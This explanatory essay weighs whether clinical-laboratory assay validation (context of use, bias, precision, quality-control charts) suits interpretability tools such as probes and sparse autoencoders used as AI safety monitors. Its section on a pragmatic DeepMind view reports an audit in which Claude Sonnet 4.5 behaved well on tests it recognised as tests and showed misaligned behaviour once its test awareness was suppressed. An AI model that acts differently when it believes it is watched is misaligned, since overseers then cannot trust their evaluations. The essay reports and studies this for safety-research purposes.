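# Limits of the clinical-chemistry analogy for validating interpretability tools

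## Why compare interpretability tools with clinical laboratory tests?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. A network like the one behind a chatbot turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next piece of text. Its developers can look at every number, but the numbers aren't labeled, so researchers have built procedures that support claims about what a network represents or computes. Developers have begun to use some of these procedures to judge whether a system is safe to run.

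Clinical chemistry is the branch of laboratory medicine that measures substances in blood, urine and other body fluids. It faces a similar problem, since a physician cannot see how much sugar is in a patient's blood and has to trust a procedure that turns a sample into a number. The rule in laboratories is to validate a test for a stated use before anyone acts on its results. Whether that rule suits interpretability tools depends on how similar they are to laboratory tests.

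### What the tools take in and give out

Most interpretability tools start from *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes an input.

A *probe* takes activations and returns a score. To build one, a researcher gathers texts with and without some property, records the activations they produce, and fits a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives a typical design. A text of S tokens (words or parts of words) produces a table A with S rows, one activation per row, and the probe computes p(A) = σ(f(A)), where f reduces the table to one number and the sigmoid function σ maps that number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe takes little extra compute because the network already computes the activations when it answers a user. A probe supports a claim such as "this is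 a conversation in which a mistake could do serious harm". However, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it tests only whether the information can be decoded from the activations, and the network itself may not use that information.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …, in which nearly all the weights h are zero. Each direction is called a *feature*. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which lets them make claims such as "this sentence activates the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge". Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, describes two weaknesses of sparse autoencoders in *Methodological disaster zone*, his annotations to a rap song about the field's quarrels. The reconstruction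 always loses something, because the pressure to use few features reduces accuracy. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show which dictionary is the true one, since different dictionaries can reconstruct the activation equally well.

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, when the network responded to a particular input. A claim based on such a graph might be that, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the network activated a feature for Texas, and that feature raised the score of "Austin".

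In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activation at a chosen location from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. For example, a network might refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one. If copying an activation from the first run into the second makes the network refuse the harmless request, the researcher can claim that "this layer carries information that triggers refusal". Unlike a probe's score, this result is evidence about causes. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions that any intervention may also disturb the network in other ways, which leaves the importance of the patched part uncertain.

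*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the description. The comparison with clinical chemistry concerns the third step.

### What a glucose test measures

To measure glucose, a laboratory spins the cells out of a blood sample and mixes the remaining plasma with an enzyme that acts on glucose. The resulting reactions produce a compound that absorbs ultraviolet light. An analyser measures the absorbance and converts it into a glucose concentration by comparing it with that of samples with known glucose concentrations.

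The *assay* is the whole procedure, from reagents to arithmetic. The *analyte* is the substance it is meant to detect, here glucose. The narrower term *measurand* means the quantity that someone intends to measure, a definition that *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) takes from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard glossary of measurement science. For a glucose test, the measurand could be the concentration of glucose in plasma after an overnight fast. Specifying plasma matters because whole blood from the same draw gives a value roughly a tenth lower (red cells hold less water). Chip makers have the same difficulty with the width of a line on a wafer, which could mean the width at the top, the width at the bottom or some average. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026) warns that different measurement processes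 can report different quantities under one name.

The *context of use* specifies what a test result will be used to decide, about whom, and under which conditions. One example is diagnosing diabetes in a fasting adult, using a glucose threshold of 7.0 millimoles per litre. Another is checking at home whether a patient's glucose has dropped dangerously low. A finger-prick meter with a 10% error can be accurate enough for the home check but still misdiagnose people whose glucose is near the threshold.

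*Fit-for-purpose validation* builds on this. It means showing by experiment that a method performs well enough for one stated use, with more evidence required when more depends on the result. The term is used more in drug development and clinical trials than in routine hospital laboratory work. Kohn and Ivy (2016), in *Confronting the Care Delivery Challenges Arising from Precision Medicine*, apply it to biomarkers, which are measured characteristics that indicate some biological state. They base the strictness of validation on the risk to the patient, with biomarkers that select patients or treatments in the most demanding category and exploratory ones in the least. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction in *Bioanalytical Method Validation for Biomarkers* (2026). It recommends full validation when the data will support a drug's approval or its dosing instructions.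 When the data will only help a company decide whether to continue with a candidate drug, the company determines how much validation is appropriate.

### A plausible number from a broken instrument

Laboratory instruments often keep displaying a number when they fail. They drift, saturate, run into detection limits and respond to interfering substances, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes the same problem in measurements of network internals, which "return a plausible number instead of an error". The paper documents six failures, all of which first looked like findings.

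One of them came from asking whether refusal in a language model is related to morality. Reblitz-Richardson had a direction in activation space that separates refusing from complying, and a three-dimensional subspace built from directions that mark moral content. The projection score measured how much of a direction's length falls inside the subspace, from 0 to 1. A low score for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal is separate from moral content in the network. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson also projected directions already known to be moral, holding each out in turn. At the token just before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, begins its answer, these scored between 0.40 and 0.47. Random directions with the same spread as the network's activations reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile. The known moral directions did not stand out from chance, so a low score for refusal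 would have been uninformative, like a low reading from a glucose analyser that cannot distinguish sugar water from plain water.

The cause was the small number of dimensions that the activations occupy at this token. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the activations along their principal axes, estimates that number, and here it was 14.7. In a space of d effective dimensions, a random direction has roughly √(3/d) of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace. For d = 14.7 that is about 0.45, which matches the value for the moral directions. At the tokens that carry the text of the request, the ratio was between 40 and 63, which lowers the value for a random direction to between 0.22 and 0.27, so a moral direction could score noticeably higher than a random one.

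Another failure involved attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In models that normalise their activations after a block of computation instead of before it, a naive method of estimating each head's contribution overstated it about threefold. The evidence for all six failures comes from four models in a single research programme, and each failure was established on one or two of them. This is enough to show that such errors happen, but not to estimate how common they are.

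Many people who use these tools would be unable to notice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. In practice, 44.1% had run into the problem of not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either had not evaluated whether the explanation was faithful to the model or had assumed that it was. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who like these methods. The same team used a language model to classify 617 conference papers on explainability, and found that 77% proposed a new method while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, add that researchers frequently validate a method on only a handful of very specific examples. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) graded four common families of methods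 for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none met all three. Probing passed on reproducibility and got a "maybe" on the other two, while sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility.

### Should the findings wait for better methods?

One response is to leave such findings alone until the methods improve. The field's record gives critics some support. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reviews a decade and a half of projects and concludes that none of the celebrated findings has "stood the test of time". Even Potts, who defends the field, granted in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he had no success story in AI safety to point to.

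Interpretability researchers supply the rest of the objection, though they mostly don't draw its conclusion. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan complains that researchers cannot agree on what features are or how to extract them. Leo Gao of OpenAI reports in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the strongest metrics anyone can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers fall back on weaker ones. Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the current wave of methods has entered a crisis and that a new wave may be close. If he is right, a careful validation of today's tools would certify tools that may soon be replaced.

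Better calibration would not answer one version of the objection. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* likens activation patching to the lesion experiments of neuroscience, in which a researcher disables a part and observes what stops working. Such experiments fail to reveal how a microprocessor works, even though engineers understand the device completely. They can measure the effects of each lesion accurately and still not explain the design.

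Fit-for-purpose validation checks whether a result is good enough for its intended use. Physicians tested urine for sugar with copper reagents for decades before anyone isolated insulin, and the tests were useful even though diabetes was poorly understood. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar argument about sparse autoencoders. Its authors spent much of 2024 on the method, partly on lowering its approximation error, and came to ask "What error do we need", which can't be answered without specifying a task.

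The DeepMind researchers' leading example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at telling a test from real use, and behaved well when it recognised a test. The auditors derived a direction associated with this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%. The auditors understood very little of what was going on inside the model, but they did not need to for this purpose. The DeepMind researchers also note that, in such work, it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from the loss of test awareness rather than from a side effect of the intervention. A clinical chemist would recognise this problem as interference, and it is why fit-for-purpose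 validation also requires showing that the tool is good enough.

This reply works better for some claims than for others. A probe that selects conversations for human review has to rank them well, but it doesn't have to explain the model's mechanism. An attribution graph offered as an explanation of how a model reached a dangerous decision does have to get the mechanism right, so the microprocessor argument still applies to it. Validation may also show that a tool is unfit for every proposed use. Waiting would then be correct, but the decision would be based on testing the tool for those uses rather than on a general judgment about the field.

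Waiting is also a problem, because people who act on probe readings already need to know how far to trust them. Probes began as a way to find out what information a frozen network holds, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how they were turned into active safety monitors. Despite their criticism, Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask for a pause. They report the opposing view that many existing methods are "fundamentally broken or misleading" and that refining them would be wasted effort. They answer that clear goals and evaluations would serve future methods too.

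### The argument by analogy

Several authors have looked to other fields for help with this. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) calls for a "model metrology" and expects interpretability to benefit from engaging with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on neuroscience and psychology's replication crisis. Been Kim, in an essay on a scientific approach to interpretability, compares building tools with developing drugs, including clinical trials. Reblitz-Richardson comes closest to laboratory practice by calibrating instruments against positive controls. The argument for adopting the clinical laboratory's standard is a proposal assembled from the interpretability and clinical-chemistry literatures, and it should not be attributed to any of these authors. It has seven premises and a conclusion.

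1. An interpretability tool, like an assay, turns a sample into a reading that people use as evidence about something they cannot observe directly.
2. Both can give a plausible reading when they are wrong, so the reading alone does not show whether to trust it.
3. Clinical laboratories control this danger by validating each test for a stated context of use before anyone acts on it.
4. An interpretability tool has a definite target that is the same from one network to the next, as glucose is the same from one patient to the next.
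5. What a validation establishes on some networks still holds for the networks on which people later use the tool.
6. The procedure that people validate is the procedure they go on to use, and the evaluators do not reshape it along the way.
7. People use the tool often enough, on cases whose true answer comes to light, to learn how often it errs.
8. Therefore interpretability should adopt the clinical standard, and nobody should act on a tool's reading before someone has validated the tool for that use.

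The analogy depends mainly on premises 4 to 7, and each of them could fail because of a difference between the two fields. If one fails, the analogy no longer supports the validation requirements that depend on that premise, but it still supports the others.

Premise 4 is doubtful if interpretability has no analyte that is stable across models. Chemists can put glucose in a bottle, whereas a feature labelled "deception" is a direction in a dictionary fitted to one network. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues more generally that the quantity a thermometer measures is defined independently of any particular thermometer, while what a learned function measures has no such independent definition. To challenge the premise on these grounds, a critic has to show that tools using the same label respond to different things, and that the mismatch would change somebody's decision. Showing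 that the direction has different coordinates in different networks would not be enough.

Developers retrain their models, update them and replace them with larger ones, which gives a reason to doubt premise 5. Gao expects many pragmatic approaches to stop working eventually for this kind of reason. The premise would fail only if ordinary model changes increased a validated tool's errors beyond what is acceptable for its use, and did so too quickly or too subtly for repeat checks to catch.

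One objection to premise 6 is that the people who evaluate interpretability tools also adapt them by choosing the layer, moving the threshold or relabelling the features. This is harmless if the tool still performs well on new cases. The premise fails if the adjustments inflate the reported results and fixing every setting in advance would make the tool useless on the next model.

The last difference is that interpretability has few repeated uses from which to learn error rates. A hospital laboratory measures glucose many times a day, but an audit before a model's release happens once for that model, and the auditors may never learn whether it had a hidden goal. A probe that monitors live conversations, however, may score millions of them, and reviewers can check a sample. So a critic of premise 7 has to say which tool they mean and show that researchers cannot estimate its error rates from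 substitute cases, such as networks trained to have a known hidden property.

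## How does clinical chemistry validate a test, and what does it rely on?

To validate a test, the people responsible for it first write down its context of use and how large an error is acceptable for that use. They then measure the test's errors and compare them with that limit. Cummings, Raynaud and colleagues (2010), in *Fit-for-purpose biomarker method validation for application in clinical trials of anticancer drugs*, start from the International Organization for Standardization's definition of validation, which requires evidence that a method meets the requirements of "a specific intended use". Under their strict reading, a team that checks its measurements against standard limits with no purpose in mind has not validated the method, although its data may still help to find faults.

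### The use and the limits

How much error is tolerable depends on the decision the test informs. Piccoli and Sauer (2019), in *Scientific and Regulatory Considerations for the Analytical Validation of Assays*, imagine a biomarker that normally sits at 5 units. If a rise of 2 units matters medically, a result of 10 ± 6 is useless, because the true value could be normal or three times normal. If only a rise of 200 units matters, the same result is good enough, since it rules that rise out. A laboratory can't tell from a blood sample how large a rise matters. Whoever requests the data has to supply the context of use, as Cowan, Kunz and Blattmann (2024) argue in *A European Bioanalysis Forum recommendation for requiring a context-of-use statement*.

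The next step is to turn that statement into acceptance limits. Laboratories that measure drug concentrations mostly use the fixed limits in ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), a guideline that drug regulators in several regions have agreed on. The average result must fall within 15% of the true concentration. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of repeated results as a percentage of their mean, must not exceed 15%. Both limits rise to 20% at the lowest concentration the method reports.

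Cummings and colleagues give 25% as the usual limit for biomarkers, but they distrust fixed limits. They point out that one common rule accepts a batch of patient results when at least four of the batch's six control samples fall within 15% of their known values, so a third of the patients' results could also be outside that limit.

Laboratories can also derive the limits from biology. The level of a substance varies from day to day within one person (CV_I) and from one person to another (CV_G). Piccoli and Sauer describe a widely accepted standard for the method's own variation, CV_A, and for its bias:

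CV_A < 0.5 × CV_I

bias < 0.25 × √(CV_I² + CV_G²)

The squares of independent variations add, so a method at the first limit increases the scatter of one person's results by about 12% (√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12). In their example, three people gave samples on three days, and the laboratory measured each sample twice. Results varied by 15.9% within a person and 27.9% between people, so both limits are about 8%.

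Either way, the limits have to be set before the experiments. A laboratory that sets them afterwards can pass any method by choosing limits just wide enough to include its results.

### The experiments

*Bias* is the average difference between a method's results and the true values. To estimate it, a laboratory measures the same patient samples with the new method and an established one, or measures a material of known concentration. Drug laboratories make such a material by adding a known amount of the drug to plasma that contains none.

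*Precision* is the agreement between repeated results. The ICH guideline sets a minimum of five repeats at each of four concentrations per run, with at least three runs over two or more days. Results usually vary more between runs than within a run, when conditions are most alike, because the spread between runs also includes differences between days, operators and batches of reagent. Those differences will also affect patients' results, so the between-run spread is the figure that matters for most uses.

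*Selectivity* is the ability to measure the analyte among everything else in the sample. Under the same guideline, a laboratory takes plasma without the drug from at least six donors and checks it for any signal. A stray signal must not exceed 20% of the signal at the lowest concentration the method reports. The laboratory also tests samples high in fat and samples with burst red cells. It separately tests compounds chemically similar to the analyte, which can seriously distort results. For example, some home glucose meters have counted maltose, another sugar, as glucose.

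The *detection limit* is the lowest concentration that the method can distinguish from zero. The lower limit of quantification is slightly higher, and is the lowest concentration at which bias and precision are acceptable. The *range* runs from there to the highest concentration that the method can measure reliably. To establish the range, the laboratory prepares samples at no fewer than six known concentrations, fits a curve to their signals, and checks that the curve reproduces the known concentrations.

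Substances that the body makes need one more test. The laboratory measures a patient's sample at several dilutions and multiplies each result by its dilution factor. The corrected results should agree, which chemists call *parallelism*. If they rise or fall steadily with dilution, the patient's molecule is probably behaving differently from the one in the calibration material.

A method is *robust* if small departures from the procedure, such as a slightly longer incubation or a warmer room, hardly change the result. *Sample stability* concerns changes in the sample before it is measured. Red cells in an unspun tube of blood go on consuming glucose, so even an accurate measurement can misrepresent the patient's glucose level. ICH calls for stability tests with at least three freeze-thaw cycles and storage at least as long as the real samples will undergo. Each laboratory has to test stability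 under its own conditions because published data are not enough.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose a glucose method has a bias of 1% and a coefficient of variation of 2%, and its use can tolerate an error of 10%. The usual estimate of total error is

total error = bias + 1.65 × CV = 1 + 1.65 × 2 = 4.3%

The factor 1.65 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. If the bias is upward, about one result in twenty will be more than 4.3% too high. Since 4.3% is less than 10%, the method passes.

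Piccoli and Sauer warn that this sum often underestimates the error that laboratories find when they compare individual results directly. For instance, a substance that interferes in only a few patients' samples barely changes the average bias, but it can make those patients' results badly wrong.

A second calculation gives the margin for things to go wrong:

margin = (allowable error − bias) / CV = (10 − 1) / 2 = 4.5 standard deviations

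If a patient's true glucose is at the diabetes threshold of 7.0 millimoles per litre, this method gives 7.07 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14. A result of 7.70 would be 10% too high, and it lies 4.5 standard deviations above the method's average. Random error alone would produce a result that high about three times in a million. If the method drifts upward by another 4%, the bias becomes 5% and the 10% limit is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. About six results in a thousand will then exceed the limit.

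Many methods have a much smaller margin for error. Piccoli and Sauer describe one with a bias of 10% and a coefficient of variation of 15%, which gives a total error of 34.75%. If it measures 40 nanograms per millilitre, the true concentration could be anywhere from about 30 to 61. Such a method might still detect a tenfold rise.

All of this is *analytical* validation, which checks whether the measured value is correct. *Clinical* validation checks whether that value identifies or predicts a disease. A test can pass one and fail the other. For example, a laboratory could measure a substance accurately and later learn that it is unrelated to the illness.

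### Which assays need which tests

Not every assay can go through all of these experiments. A laboratory can't measure bias, for example, if nobody has a sample with a known value. Cummings and colleagues sort biomarker assays by how they arrive at a result, and recommend a set of parameters for each class. The main ones are these:

| Class | How it produces a result | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
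| Definitive quantitative | Calibration with a fully characterised standard that represents the biomarker | Mass spectrometry | Accuracy, bias, precision, sensitivity, specificity, dilution, parallelism, range |
| Relative quantitative | Calibration with a standard that represents the biomarker only partly | Antibody test for a protein | The same, except accuracy |
| Quasi-quantitative | No calibration standard; the number is a property of the sample, such as its absorbance | Quantitative RT-PCR, which measures genetic material | Precision, sensitivity, specificity, range |
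| Qualitative | A grade on a scale, or yes or no | Stained tissue under a microscope | Sensitivity, specificity |

Accuracy here means how close a result is to the true value, and it includes both bias and random error. For a relative quantitative assay, the true value is unavailable, so the laboratory can measure bias only against its own imperfect standard.

The tests further down the table have shorter lists but don't take less work. Cummings and colleagues describe a kit that detects nucleosomes, fragments of packaged DNA that dying cells release. It came with a positive control but no calibration standard, and the control was dissolved in buffer, so the team could learn little from it about how the kit would behave with blood. They therefore relied mainly on real samples from a clinical trial. They ran the positive control four to six times to check that the kit was working, and measured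 up to six patients' samples again to see whether the results held. The assay was useful for tracking a drug's effect and for predicting who would respond to chemotherapy. Much of the validation for such assays can't start until patients' samples arrive.

For qualitative tests, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute recommends at least 50 positive and 50 negative specimens over 10 to 20 days if no earlier validation data exist. Fewer specimens are enough when the supplier has published a validation.

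The intended use also affects how much validation a laboratory has to do. Piccoli and Sauer require no accuracy or precision criteria for an assay that only screens ideas inside a company. An assay for choosing drug candidates needs at least two test runs. For results that will support outside decisions, they call for at least three runs with mass spectrometry and six with antibody-based assays.

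The FDA guidance on biomarkers similarly distinguishes results that support a drug's approval or dosing from results used for internal decisions. The agency issued this nonbinding guidance in January 2025 and reissued it in April 2026 with the same recommendations. The guidance lists four questions about any biomarker assay: whether the method measures the intended analyte, how much the results vary, over what range they are reliable, and how collection, handling and storage affect them.

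The guidance's brevity caused an argument, which IQVIA's *FDA Guidance for Industry on Bioanalytical Method Validation (BMV) for Biomarkers* (2025), by Stephen Lowes of that contract laboratory, describes. The European Bioanalysis Forum, an industry group, objected that the guidance never mentions context of use, and that it sends companies to the ICH guideline for the details of full validation even though that guideline excludes biomarkers. The ICH guideline excludes them because a true blank is hard to find. A laboratory can add a new drug to plasma that contains none, but a biomarker is usually present in everybody's plasma already.

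Both objections are correct about the wording, but they matter less in practice because the FDA calls for a fit-for-purpose approach and allows companies to justify departures from the ICH criteria. Lowes advises his own teams to start from those criteria and adapt them to each study's purpose.

### From the manufacturer to the hospital

Most hospital laboratories buy their common tests from a manufacturer that has already done these experiments. Under US federal rules (*Analytic Systems* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations), the laboratory's remaining work depends on whether it modifies the test. Before a laboratory reports any patient's result from an unmodified FDA-cleared test, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and range. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients.

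If the laboratory modifies the test or develops its own, it must establish all of those figures itself, along with the test's sensitivity and its response to interfering substances.

The same rules make it hard to change a procedure by accident. Staff follow a written manual, and the laboratory director must approve, sign and date every change before anyone uses it. Staff may not mix components from different lots of a reagent kit unless the manufacturer allows it. The laboratory rechecks its calibration at least every six months, and sooner after a complete change of reagents, the replacement of a critical part, or an unexplained shift in control results.

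### How daily controls catch drift

Because a method that worked last month may not work today, staff run control samples with known expected values alongside patients' samples. US rules require at least two controls with different concentrations on each day of testing, or a positive and a negative control for a yes-or-no test. The laboratory can report patients' results only after the controls meet its criteria.

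Staff plot the control results on a Levey–Jennings chart, which *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* illustrates with four weeks of invented data. The horizontal axis shows time, and horizontal lines mark the mean and one, two and three standard deviations on either side. A sudden fault appears as a single point far from the mean, and slow drift as a string of points on one side of it.

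Choosing where to set the limits is difficult. According to *Internal quality control*, a review of the practice's history, laboratories in the 1950s set them at two standard deviations, and about 5% of results from a method that is working properly fall outside that range. Limits at three standard deviations give far fewer false alarms but miss more real faults. The table compares the two for a laboratory that runs two controls a day, assuming independent and normally distributed errors. The last column shows what happens if the glucose method above drifts upward by 4%, or two of its standard deviations.

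| Limits | False alarms per control | Days with a false alarm | Chance of catching the drift on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 8.9% | 75% |
| ±3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 0.54% | 29% |

With the narrower limits, a laboratory offering 50 different tests would get four or five false alarms a day, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them. With the wider limits, it would get about one false alarm every four days but would take three or four days on average to notice the drift.

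In the 1980s James Westgard, an American clinical chemist, proposed combining several rules to get around this. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* lists some that are now in use. Staff reject a run if one control is more than three standard deviations from the mean, or if two in a row are more than 2.5 standard deviations from it on the same side. A method that is working properly would break the second rule by chance about once in 13,000 pairs of results. The aim is to catch a real error more than 90% of the time and to reject good runs less than 5% of the time. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports such rules in its latest recommendations, as Westgard (2025) notes in *2025 IFCC Recommendations for IQC*.

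No single set of quality-control rules suits every test, as *The application of sigma metrics in the laboratory to assess quality control* points out for South African laboratories. The margin from the total-error calculation helps laboratories choose rules for each test. A method with a margin of 4.5 standard deviations can drift by two and still produce very few unacceptable results, so taking a few days to detect the drift does little harm. With a margin of 3, the same drift would leave a margin of 1, and about 16% of results would exceed the allowable error, so that method needs tighter rules or more frequent controls.

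Quality control can miss serious errors if its limits are too wide. *Patient-based quality control for glucometers* examined portable glucose meters whose manufacturer had set the acceptable range for controls at 6 to 13 times the meters' real standard deviation. With those limits, the chance of detecting an error of up to 0.8 millimoles per litre ranged from 0 to 75%, depending on the error's size. An error of 0.8 is about a fifth of the true value in a patient whose glucose is around 4. When the researchers set the limits from the meters' actual performance, the low-concentration control caught every error of 0.5 or more.

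The same study tested an approach that uses patients' results as the control. A laboratory keeps a running average of them, and if the average moves while the mix of patients stays the same, the method has probably changed.

### Comparison with other laboratories

A control chart shows whether a method has changed, but if the laboratory draws the limits around its own average, the chart can't show whether the method was right to begin with. If a method has always given results 8% too high, its chart will look normal.

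In *external quality assessment*, an outside body sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the expected result. The organisers compare each result with the average of all participants or with a value from a reference method. If one laboratory's result is far from the rest, the fault is probably local. If results are high at every laboratory using the same manufacturer's kit, the fault is more likely in the kit, provided the sample is commutable, meaning that it behaves in each method as patients' blood does.

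The manufacturer, the laboratory and the outside scheme can each find errors the others would miss. The manufacturer can test many reagent lots and interfering substances, which would be too expensive for most hospitals. The laboratory can check every day how the test performs with its own staff, analysers and patients. Only the outside scheme can show how laboratories differ.

In practice, external schemes cover tests unevenly. *SPE–UHPLC–MS/MS Method for Simultaneous Quantification of 50 Pesticide Biomarkers* describes a urine test for 50 substances, of which one external scheme covers 18 and another covers 11. Even when a scheme finds a poor method, the method may stay on sale. Westgard QC's *Quality Requirements and Standards* points to a paper in which Marrington, Sinclair and MacKenzie ask why methods unfit for their purpose remain on the market despite the institutions and rules. Everyday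 quality control also differs a great deal between countries, as Wheeler, Blasutig and colleagues (2023) found in *Quality standards and internal quality control practices in medical laboratories*, a survey of national laboratory societies. The clinical standard that interpretability might borrow is therefore partly an ideal that many laboratories don't meet.

### Four supports

This system relies on four features of laboratory work, which correspond to premises 4 to 7 of the argument for extending the clinical standard to interpretability.

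The experiments on bias, selectivity, detection limit and range need *a quantity that persists across samples*. A laboratory can calibrate its analyser with bottled glucose because patients' glucose is the same molecule. If the quantity changed from sample to sample, there would be no correct result to measure errors against, and an outside scheme would have no common quantity to compare. This support is sometimes weak even in clinical chemistry, because tests for some hormones lack a common standard.

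Clinical chemistry relies on *conditions that change slowly*, so that past measurements remain useful. Last month's control limits apply only if this month's analyser, reagents and staff are much the same. The manufacturer's normal values, the six-monthly calibration check and the studies of sample stability rest on the same assumption. Laboratories can handle abrupt changes they know about, such as a new reagent or a replaced part, by checking again.

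Local verification depends on a fixed procedure that others check. A hospital can confirm the manufacturer's figures with a short experiment only because it runs the procedure that the manufacturer tested. Acceptance limits also need a fixed procedure, because a team that adjusts a method until it passes has partly fitted the method to the test samples. Robustness tests show how closely the procedure must be followed. Regulators and external quality assessment schemes do the outside checking.

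*High volume* matters most for measuring precision and for monitoring a test in routine use. A standard deviation estimated from 20 results is typically off by about 16%, and one from 200 results by about 5%, so a laboratory that rarely runs a test can't set its control limits with much confidence. Running averages of patients' results need even more data. Outside schemes need many participating laboratories, and establishing normal values requires testing many healthy people.

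A laboratory needs none of the four to state a test's use or to set an acceptance limit based on the consequences of a wrong decision. It could do both for a test that it will run only once. A limit based on biological variation, however, requires repeated samples from several people.

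## Does the same quantity exist in different models?

Glucose is the same molecule in every patient, but what an interpretability tool measures may not be the same in every model. Suppose a team tests a deception probe thoroughly on model A and then wants to use it on model B. The results from A, including the probe's error rates, are evidence about B only if the probe measures the same thing in both models.

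This is the objection to premise 4, and it is hard to assess because "the same thing" can mean at least three things. Two models might share:

- *a dictionary entry*, meaning that a sparse autoencoder trained on each model finds a matching feature;
- *readable information*, meaning that a classifier can recover the same property from both models' activations;
- *a causal role*, meaning that changing the corresponding part of each model changes its behaviour in the same way.

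Two models can share a quantity in one sense but not in another. For example, a probe might detect from either model's activations that a text is in French, even though the two models' dictionaries divide French into different features and only one model uses the information to predict the next word.

What the team carries over to model B also matters. It could move the finished probe with every weight fixed, or move only the recipe and fit a new probe to B's activations using the same texts and labels. The recipe works if B holds the information anywhere the classifier can find it, but the finished probe also needs that information to be in a place that corresponds to its place in A.

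### Dictionary entries

For sparse autoencoders, the trouble starts before a second model is involved. Training begins from random numbers, which a *seed* determines. If features were simply properties of the model, the choice of seed shouldn't matter. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and changed only the seed. Each dictionary had 16,384 features. They took one dictionary and looked for each of its features in the other 95, counting a match when two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees. (This sounds lenient, but random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never come so close.) The reappearance rate of a feature is then

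p = (number of other dictionaries with a match) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports less agreement, with often fewer than 50% of features staying the same across seeds. The figure presumably depends on the model, the dictionary and how closely features must match to count as the same, so a rate from one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

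Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that features will recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, and compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with a reference dictionary trained on activations from 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was fairly close to the reference, but only 2% of the features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

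Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such runs will end up with the same features if they optimize the same objective, have enough data and train successfully, and if every optimal solution contains the same features, apart from their order. The seed experiments suggest that at least one of these conditions often fails in practice.

In GPT-2, the features that failed to recur (the unstable features) were mostly minor. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for their lower activity, but this still reduced reconstruction quality much less than switching off the stable features did.

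That is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know what a model mostly does, but a safety team is often looking for something rare. A feature for a hidden goal might be active on very few tokens of ordinary text, so it would resemble the unstable features in frequency and the stable ones in meaning. The GPT-2 results don't settle whether such a feature would be stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the unstable features from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from other runs. Features can share a subspace without matching individually. For example, one run might place its features along the three axes of a three-dimensional subspace, while another run has a feature that points equally between all three. That feature's cosine similarity with each axis is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it matches none of them at the 0.7 threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues also built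 artificial data with known features, and training could recover the subspace those features spanned without recovering the features themselves. So a sparse autoencoder can miss individual features even when they are known to exist.

The subspaces in this experiment are too large to serve as validation targets instead. By one estimate, the unstable features occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, far too many to represent a single concept such as deception. Smaller subspaces tied to single concepts may also recur, but researchers would have to show this for each concept.

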